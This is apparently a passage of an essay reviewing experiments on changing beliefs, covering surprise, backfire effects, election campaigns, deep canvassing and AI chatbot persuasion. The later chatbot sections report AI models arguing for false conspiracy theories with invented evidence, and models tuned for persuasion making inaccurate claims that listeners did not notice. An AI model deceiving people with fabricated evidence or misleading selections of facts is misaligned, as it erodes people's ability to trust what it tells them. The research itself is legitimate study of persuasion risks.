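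Across all sixteen quantities, greater surprise predicted greater improvement, even when immigration was excluded, and the link was no weaker after twelve weeks. The link may be partly arithmetic, since pupils whose first guesses were wildly wrong were likely to feel surprised and also had the most room to improve. Pupils could also remember how many people are in prison without changing their minds about prisons.

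An earlier experiment they describe tested something closer to opinion. People guessed how common abortion is in the United States, said how common they would like it to be, and reconsidered their preference after learning the true figure. When the question was about abortions per birth, their guesses were badly off, and many changed their preference by far more than the correction required, a change like going from wanting half as many abortions to wanting a tenth as many. When the question was about abortions per fertile woman, their guesses were much closer, and most people just rescaled their old preference. Both questions concerned the same number of abortions, so a persuader can make a true fact more surprising by choosing how to put it. All of these surprises consisted of a number and a sentence or two, which counts against step 2, the claim that text can't supply surprising evidence.

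### Whether the feeling of surprise matters

A prediction error could change a belief without the feeling of surprise contributing anything, though the feeling does roughly track the error. In a small second experiment by Munnich and colleagues, 14 high-school students said in advance which answers would surprise them and how confident they were. These responses predicted how surprised they said they felt when they saw the true figures.

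In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) had 446 people guess the weights of five strangers from photographs. On average, people were 66% confident of being within ten pounds, but they were right only 36% of the time. The more confident they had been, the more surprised they felt when they were wrong.

In the next study, 115 people made ten guesses about weights and ten about which ball would come out of a bingo cage, each time giving a range they thought had a 50% chance of including the answer. After a miss, they gave a wider range on the next question, but how surprised they said they were made no further difference to its width. Moore and Schatz call this "a profound failure of the functional role of surprise".

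That verdict seems too harsh. About two-thirds of the answers in this study fell inside people's 50% ranges, so people were already too cautious and had no reason to become less confident. Seeing one bingo ball also doesn't help anyone predict the next. Still, we'd expect this result if being wrong changes beliefs and the feeling of surprise is mostly a by-product.

People are also less likely to share surprising information. Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024), in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, used made-up evidence to convince some people that risk-takers make good firefighters and others that they make bad ones. Participants then played an editorial assistant and chose which new information to pass on to a newspaper's editor. They found information that contradicted their new belief more surprising but were less likely to pass it on.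 A second experiment, about whether a country should be allowed to join the European Union, had the same result.

### Welcome and unwelcome news

News that contradicts people's expectations often contradicts their hopes too, so a study of surprise may be measuring wishful thinking. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) separated expectations from hopes during the 2016 US presidential campaign, when many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win. The study had 811 usable participants, half of whom wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. Participants placed a pointer on a scale from "Hillary Clinton" to "Donald Trump" to show who they thought would win. They were then randomly assigned to read a passage about national polls that stressed either that Clinton was likely to win or that Trump was, and placed the pointer again.

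People moved further towards the polls when the news was welcome, whether or not they had expected it. They also moved further when the news contradicted their expectation, but many had started out almost certain and had no room to become more so. Tappin and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 370 people who had started within 25 points of the middle. These people moved a median of 3.1 points towards welcome news and 0.7 points towards unwelcome news. They moved 2.0 points when the news contradicted their expectation and 1.8 points when it confirmed it, which is no reliable difference. Hope mattered more than expectation, though neither moved people far. (For someone near the middle, of course, neither result would have been a great surprise.)

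In a doctoral thesis, Razi found that people learned more from good news than from bad news about their own futures even when the news was labeled false. It is worrying that they learned anything from news they had been told was false.

Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, think surprise can override this sort of bias. Four days before the 2024 election, they showed 268 Americans a forecaster's opinion that Trump would win and another 260 a different forecaster's prediction that Kamala Harris would. They randomly named either *The New York Times* or Fox News as the source. Beliefs changed most among Republicans who read in the *Times* that Trump would win and Democrats who read on Fox that Harris would. The researchers conclude that surprise drove these changes, because neither outlet usually favours the side its report favoured.

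The researchers inferred surprise from the pairing of outlet and reader and never asked anyone how surprised they were. Both groups were also reading what they hoped was true, from an outlet with no obvious motive to please them, so they had less reason to discount it as biased. In the Trump experiment, changing the outlet made no statistically significant difference to how much people's views changed.

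Most of the beliefs in these experiments mattered little to the people who held them, and except in the eighth-graders' memory test, the researchers measured change within minutes. Alyssa Sinclair, who found that people with right-wing authoritarian attitudes updated their beliefs less after feedback, told PsyPost that her materials had avoided strongly politicised beliefs (*Right-wing authoritarians are less likely to update false beliefs after corrective feedback*). *The Fairest Test*, an essay about using AI to write arguments tailored to each person, points out that even a heated topic doesn't ensure that participants care about it. If everyone in a study reads about gun control, some will care deeply and others not at all, and the average will hide how the committed ones respond.

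### Anxiety and hostility

People who are loyal to a politician or a party have something to lose by changing their minds. The political scientist George Marcus and his colleagues think anxiety can loosen that loyalty. According to their theory of affective intelligence, people deal with politics mostly by habit, but part of the mind keeps comparing what they see with what they expect. A mismatch could be a threat, so it makes them anxious. The anxiety interrupts the habit, and they start to pay attention and think. In surveys during presidential elections, Marcus and his colleagues found that anxious voters paid more attention to the campaign and learned more about it than calm ones.

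Redlawsk (2002) found that people sometimes liked a favourite candidate more after learning something bad about them, perhaps because they defended their choice by recalling everything good they knew. This is the opposite of what we would expect if bad news made voters think again.

In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) asked whether enough bad news eventually turns voters against a candidate they like. Participants first came to like a candidate and then saw varying amounts of bad news about them. A little bad news raised participants' opinion of the candidate, but beyond a certain amount, more bad news lowered it. Participants grew more anxious as they approached that point. Emmerson (2006) described an early version of the study in *The Tipping Point*, a simulated presidential primary in which researchers tracked what people looked up about the candidates,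 how they felt and how they rated them.

This is evidence that changing a belief doesn't require a single shock, because the voters turned after many items, none of which had to be dramatic. Redlawsk and colleagues note that a Bayesian would also expect enough evidence to eventually outweigh any starting opinion. The first part of the curve is harder to explain with Bayes' rule, since bad news that a person believes shouldn't improve her opinion of a candidate.

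It is less clear whether anxiety made the voters turn against their candidate. More bad news would make people both more anxious and more doubtful about their candidate, so anxiety and doubt could rise together even if neither caused the other. Two other experiments used political advertisements to make people anxious. They gave conflicting results on whether anxiety helped people remember information, and in one of them the anxious participants didn't look for more information. Redlawsk and colleagues suggest that the theory may hold only when people have a great deal to be anxious about.

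Later experiments have generally not supported the claim that unwelcome information strengthens people's views. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim (2025) ran two experiments on 6,020 people in total, using evidence for or against the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Barack Obama signed. Democrats and Republicans both moved in the direction of the evidence, even when they didn't like it. This generally held for both weak and strong evidence, and for both attitudes to the law and beliefs about its effects. Kim also questioned people in four waves and found they forgot unwelcome information no faster than welcome information.

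Kim then provoked some randomly chosen participants into feeling hostile to the other party before they read the evidence. For some of them, Kim also added insults to the message. The provoked participants gave less weight to unwelcome evidence and more to welcome evidence, and the two parties disagreed more after reading the same information than before. In the calm condition, people had changed their opinions almost exactly as much as unbiased Bayesians would have.

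So the "emotionally charged" part of step 1 combines feelings that may have opposite effects. Anxiety may make people more receptive to unwelcome evidence, though the support for that is mixed, while Kim's experiments show fairly clearly that hostility makes them less receptive. A terrorist attack usually makes people both frightened and angry, and we can't tell from these experiments which feeling would have the stronger effect.

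## Experiments with human persuaders

Political scientists have also tested persuasion on questions people care about, such as gun control and whom to vote for, with the kinds of news stories, adverts and doorstep conversations that real persuaders use. During the 2010s, many people took one early result to mean that persuasion was counterproductive, because facts that contradict a person's politics would only strengthen their false beliefs.

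### Whether facts backfire

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reports an experiment from autumn 2005 in which 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story. In it, President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq in words that could suggest Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For some students, chosen at random, the story added that an official report had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons just before the invasion but that Hussein had hidden or destroyed them.

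Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a backfire effect. They suggested that people mentally argue against unwelcome news and can end up with more reasons for their old view than before.

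Thirty-three people is a very small group, and conservatives could accept the report and still agree with the statement, since the report might have missed weapons that Hussein had hidden. Nyhan and Reifler tried again in spring 2006 with a simpler story and question, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. Nyhan (2021) reports in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that two of the pair's five experiments showed a backfire, and he concludes from later research that such effects are extremely rare.

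The 2005 experiment also tested whether fear makes people cling to their beliefs. Some of the students first wrote about what would happen to them when they died. Writing about death made no reliable difference to their belief in the weapons or to the effect of the correction.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any of 52 issues. In an early version with 36 issues, reported by Poynter (2016), only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording eliminated the effect. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the accuracy of liberals' beliefs on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%.

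The idea that evidence polarizes people is older than the Iraq study. In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students two studies, one with evidence that the death penalty deters crime and one with evidence that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported that their views had become stronger. But every student saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and people may be poor judges of how their own views have changed.

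In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the study with nearly 700 people and randomly assigned the evidence each person read. Reading two reports that the death penalty reduces crime, rather than two that it increases crime, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty rose less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

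In a second experiment, about 1,170 people watched two videos each about the minimum wage. Those who saw two videos in favour of raising it wanted an average minimum of $10.93 an hour, and those who saw two against wanted $8.67. In a third experiment, 1,392 people saw graphs about gun control and 730 saw none, and the graphs barely changed opinion. The experiment took place about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, and Guess and Coppock think the national debate at the time may explain the weak effects. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects on supporters, opponents and moderates were in the direction of the evidence.

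A few people could react against the evidence without it showing in the average, so these experiments can't prove that backfire never happens. But they do weaken one laboratory result. In the simulated election campaign by Redlawsk and colleagues, voters seemed to like their candidate more after a little bad news, but Guess and Coppock point out that the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

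### Small movements in every group

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that information moves people on both sides of an issue in the same direction and by about the same amount. The shift is usually small, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation.

In one of the book's examples, 860 people recruited online and 518 policy professionals took a survey about tax. Some of them, chosen at random, first read a newspaper column in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, proposed a 14.5% flat tax. Among the people recruited online, the column raised Republicans' support for a flat tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' support by 0.54. Among the professionals, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Both parties moved towards Paul's view, though "parallel" is a loose description of the effects, since they were about twice as large for Republicans.

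Bayes' rule predicts something close to this. If two people agree that a piece of evidence has a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of a claim, the one who starts at 30% confidence should rise to 39% and the one who starts at 70% should rise to 78%. They still disagree almost as much as before, so an observer who looks only at the gap between them may conclude that neither took the evidence into account.

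Coppock's claim doesn't cover group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. A political message can therefore move people in opposite directions by telling them who supports a position, rather than by giving reasons for it.

People keep, on average, a third to a half of the initial shift ten days later. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five columns, including Paul's, which moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale. According to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), the effect had roughly halved after ten days but changed little from then to day 30. The researchers estimated that a column costs about 50 cents to $3 per mind changed.

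### Election campaigns

Election campaigns are much less persuasive. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) analysed 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, canvassing and adverts, and added nine new studies. On average, contact in the two months before a general election had no effect on which candidate people chose. The paper's best guess from the earlier experiments was that such contact wins over one voter in 800, and its most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

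Their own studies tested door-to-door conversations, which they thought were the most promising method. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. The average effect was again zero. This is stronger evidence than Stein Lubrano's about televised debates, because the studies randomly selected which voters heard the message, and the opposing campaign couldn't target a reply to only those voters.

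Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Participants watched one or two campaign adverts, or an advert for car insurance, and then answered a survey. The campaign adverts moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack adverts and positive ones, so the small average isn't the result of large effects in these groups cancelling out.

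### Why campaigns do worse than newspaper columns

One possible reason is inattention, since people outside an experiment may never see the message. Nyhan reports that before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. But inattention can't be the whole reason, because the voters on the doorstep heard the canvassers, and more than 90% of the people who watched a campaign advert in the experiments remembered seeing one.

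Competing messages explain more, because by the last weeks of a general election voters have already heard most of the information they care to remember, and most of them choose by party label. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns persuade people in primaries and in votes on single issues, where there is no party label, even when the contest is close. Contact many months before a general election also has an immediate effect, but it fades before election day. Close to the election, the same tactics have no effect even at first. The gun-control experiment fits this pattern, since it was run during a national argument. By contrast, few people reading a column about a flat tax will have heard much about the subject that month.

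Belief changes can fade whether they come from arguments or events. In April 2011 Barack Obama answered the false claim that he was born abroad by releasing his full birth certificate, a public event that provided unusually clear evidence. More Americans then believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the number had fallen back to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes the persistence of false beliefs partly to politicians and media who keep repeating them to their own side.

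AI persuasion, too, may be weaker outside assigned tasks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a shift of 0.36 standard deviations after one assigned conversation, but only 0.068 among people the AI reached in the field.

Campaigns can win more votes by finding out who is persuadable. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, report that Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual ways of choosing whom to visit.

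### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Deep canvassing is the best-known exception to these small, short-lived effects. Scientific American reports that the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method after Californians voted to ban same-sex marriage. In 2014 *Science* published a paper by LaCour and Green that found deep canvassing remarkably effective, but the journal retracted it the following May. LaCour denied wrongdoing but said the original data no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*.

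Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested the method in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and activists feared a backlash. Canvassers knocked unannounced and spent about ten minutes with each voter. They said there might be a vote on repealing the new law and asked what the voter thought. They then showed a video with arguments on both sides and explained what "transgender" means. Next, they asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this resembled what transgender people go through. Finally, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and how.

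Before the conversations, Broockman and Kalla recruited 1,825 registered voters for what looked like an unrelated online survey. They randomly assigned half to the conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling, and 501 people answered the door. They ran four more surveys, from three days to three months later, and hid the few relevant questions among dozens of others.

Voters who had the conversation about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a feeling thermometer than voters who had talked about recycling. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters who had discussed transgender people were still more accepting three months later. The conversation worked on both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

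The evidence about the law is weaker. Three days and three weeks after the conversation, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender". They registered this reasoning in advance and defined the word in the later surveys. At six weeks, the treated group's support was 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale. Everyone then watched an attack advert, which lowered support in both groups but left a gap of 0.40. By three months the advert's effect had worn off, and the gap was 0.30. The last two gaps are statistically significant only by a more lenient, one-sided test.

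The table gives the main results as a share of each scale's full length, except for campaign contact, where it gives the share of voters won over.

| Message | What it changed | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper column | Support for a policy | 8% | About 4% after 30 days |
| Presidential advert | Opinion of a candidate | 1% | Not measured |
| Campaign contact near a general election | Choice of candidate | About 0.1% | Not applicable |
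| Deep canvassing | Warmth towards transgender people | 10% | Greater acceptance after three months |
| Deep canvassing | Support for the law | 6% at six weeks | 5% after three months |

The conversation changed support for a policy no more than a newspaper column did, though the comparison is rough because the issues and the people were different. The conversation's effect was unusual mainly because it lasted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) treats professional canvassers as a natural benchmark for AI because conversations like this one have lasting effects.

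### Which part of the conversation matters

Broockman and Kalla could not tell which part of the conversation caused the effect. Friendly talk with a visitor doesn't seem to be enough, because the comparison group also had a visitor and conversations with election canvassers usually have no effect.

In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published a more direct test, in which canvassers talked to voters about unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that used arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the canvasser and the voter also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, otherwise identical conversations reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, though only by about 0.08 standard deviations. Kalla and Broockman later compared storytelling techniques and found evidence that it helps for voters to hear about the experiences of someone in the group concerned. Levine describes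 a 2022 trial in which canvassers succeeded by listening for each voter's moral values and then appealing to those values.

A conversation might change people's views about policy by warming their feelings towards a group. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) uses the Miami data to show how researchers might study this. They can't simply compare treated voters whose feelings warmed with voters whose feelings warmed after talking about recycling. The treatment affects whose feelings warm, so the two sets of voters may be different kinds of people.

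Deep canvassing has elements of argument, emotion and relationship. The relationship is slight, because the canvasser is a stranger who leaves after ten minutes. The conversation is often emotional, since canvassers ask people to recall being hurt. It also includes an argument that because it was wrong for people to treat you badly for being different, it is wrong for them to treat transgender people that way. Voters supply the premise from memory, so they don't need to wonder whether an interested party selected or invented it. That might help explain why the effect lasts, although these experiments don't test it. The 2020 results suggest that impersonal reasons alone would not have worked as well.

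### What one message can do

These experiments partly support step 1, the claim that large shifts of opinion need surprising, emotionally charged evidence. A single ordinary message rarely produces a large shift, and even more rarely a lasting one. But the most durable effect came from a conversation about something the voter already remembered, which was emotional but not very surprising.

A small average effect can also include large changes in a few people. If a message raises support on a yes-or-no question by five percentage points, one person in twenty, on balance, has changed sides. Small shifts might also add up. For example, a reader who saw a new column every month and kept a quarter of a point from each would move three points in a year, half the length of a seven-point scale. But this would require every column to offer new reasons and nobody to rebut them, and in a general election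 somebody always does. Nyhan's review also found that the effects of corrections often neither last nor accumulate.

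## Experiments with persuasive chatbots

A chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons, which a newspaper column can't do, and can draw on far more facts than any canvasser can remember. Researchers have tested what difference this makes on tens of thousands of people, mostly in Britain and the United States. People's views often shift more right after a conversation with a chatbot than after a column, an advert or a doorstep visit, but most of these shifts fade.

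### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as the need to feel in control. If they are right, evidence should do little to change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the usual rebuttals were too general. A committed believer knows many pieces of supposed evidence, and a standard rebuttal doesn't address most of them.

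In the two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a short summary of the theory, and each person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned some people to three rounds of typed conversation with the model, which received their reasons and instructions to talk them out of the theory. The others chatted with it about an unrelated topic. The conversations took about eight minutes, and people knew they were talking to an AI.

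Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, about a fifth of its starting level each time. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended up rating their belief below 50, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. Even people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world moved by about 6 points. Belief had not risen again ten days or two months after the first experiment.

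These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. In 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* alerted readers of the journal *Science* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had put stray rows into the public dataset. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the average reduction was still about 20%. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

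Related trials suggest that the method works fairly widely. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, used it on beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that it also works when people think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on a special trust in AI. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Typed conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting, even though the event was sudden and emotional.

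### Facts and other ingredients

*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation to see which features mattered. The effect persisted in most versions, and the researchers attribute it to the facts presented in the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults as participants, so it could measure more precisely what makes chatbots persuasive. Its 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

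| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Training that selects persuasive replies (freely available models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This raised a small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with that of a much larger commercial model. Ordinary commercial training also affected persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold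 increase in computing power.

They also randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight persuasive strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, which recasts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

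Kalla and Broockman had found that personal stories worked in doorstep conversations, but arguments alone did not. That may be compatible with what Hackenburg and colleagues found, because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to exchange. The doorstep studies also measured hostility towards a group of people for months afterwards, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared the strategies by measuring agreement with a policy a few minutes later.

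Facts also seem to persuade voters during a campaign. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. About six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Tadepalli says the effects across the three elections were several times those of a typical political advert.

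Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, notes that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so this is weaker evidence than the British experiment. For example, a model might use emotional appeals mainly with people whom facts have already failed to persuade.

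Not every trial has found that conversation helps persuade people. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change Americans' views on immigration or on whether teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom. Some participants read a single generic message, some read a single message that GPT-4 had tailored to their traits and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In the conversations, the model either argued directly or asked questions that might lead participants to find their own reasons to change their minds.

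All four approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar for tailoring. The studies disagree about conversation, possibly because Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments similar across all four approaches. If conversation helps mainly by making room for more facts, it should help less when the content stays the same.

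*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen et al., 2025) found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. The experiment had 5,267 participants and covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Getting people to watch a minute of video is also much easier than getting them to talk with a chatbot.

In the newest trial, which used telephone calls instead of typed messages, Busby and colleagues had an AI argue with about 4,300 Americans about spending on either defence or aid to the poor, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. The calls lasted only two or three minutes, but on average people moved towards the AI's side, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). They moved further on defence than on aid. Whether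 the voice sounded male or female made no overall difference, although *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, mentions a penalty for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes.

### A contest with expert humans

Humans were still more persuasive than AI in some tests in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that spoken conversations with the model changed people's opinions only 65% as much as conversations with humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested newer models against much more skilled people with stronger incentives.

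In the four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations, and nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policies, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders had instructions to lead with information.

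The human persuaders came from four groups: ordinary people from a survey panel, people who had finished in roughly the top tenth of a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to use, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best performers in every group except the survey panel won up to £1,000.

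| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The most persuasive human moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI's average in the same experiments. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They became about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

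Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. The AI didn't cause all of these switches, because people's answers usually vary a little each time they are asked, and some people near the midpoint would have crossed it anyway. But this variation should be equally common after talking to a human, so it doesn't explain the gap.

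The AI's advantage seems to lie in how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater and made people wait as long for each message. This version had no lead over the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

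Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the group was (R² = 0.89). Accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. These figures compare group averages, so they don't show how well the number of claims predicts any one person's response. The slower AI also differed in ways other than the number of claims. People felt less understood by it, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

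The researchers can't say why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one claim a given person finds convincing. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. That would be a mistake if the model could have produced an equally long list for the other side.

Facts may be less useful for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get British adults to sign real petitions and donate money. Conversations dense with information were less effective at this than at changing attitudes. So in the contest's final experiment, where the AI competed with canvassers from the same firm at fundraising, the researchers told the AI to focus on facts about what a donation would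 achieve. Everyone received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

### Persuasion with false claims

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to The Good Men Project, David Rand, who worked on that study and on the conspiracy experiments, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. Listeners don't seem to notice the inaccuracies. In the contest with humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

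In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested whether truth gives a persuader any advantage. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The 1.5-point difference in the size of these effects could be due to chance.

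Debunking produced more of the largest changes, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour of the theory. False arguments seem to have convinced many people that a theory might be partly true, while true arguments led fewer people to reject it completely.

Corrections also worked. One participant started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation rebutting that evidence, it fell to 10%. On average in the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers provided the correction within minutes and admitted that the AI had misled people, neither of which a real propagandist would do.

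When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its success at promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. But it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer.

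Newer models differed widely in how far they complied with instructions to promote a theory. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

After a debunking conversation, the proportion of people who would share a post in favour of their theory fell by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory had much less effect on what people would post, even when the arguments had changed their beliefs.

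### How long the shifts last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contest between AI and human persuaders. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people answered again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI had initially moved people by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. Human persuaders had initially moved people by 7.3 points, and the remaining 0.4 was too small to distinguish from zero.

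| Topic of the conversation | Time since the conversation | Share of the first shift remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | No detectable loss |
| British policies (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| British policies (2026 contest) | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |
| Giving to Save the Children | About 4½ months | None detectable |

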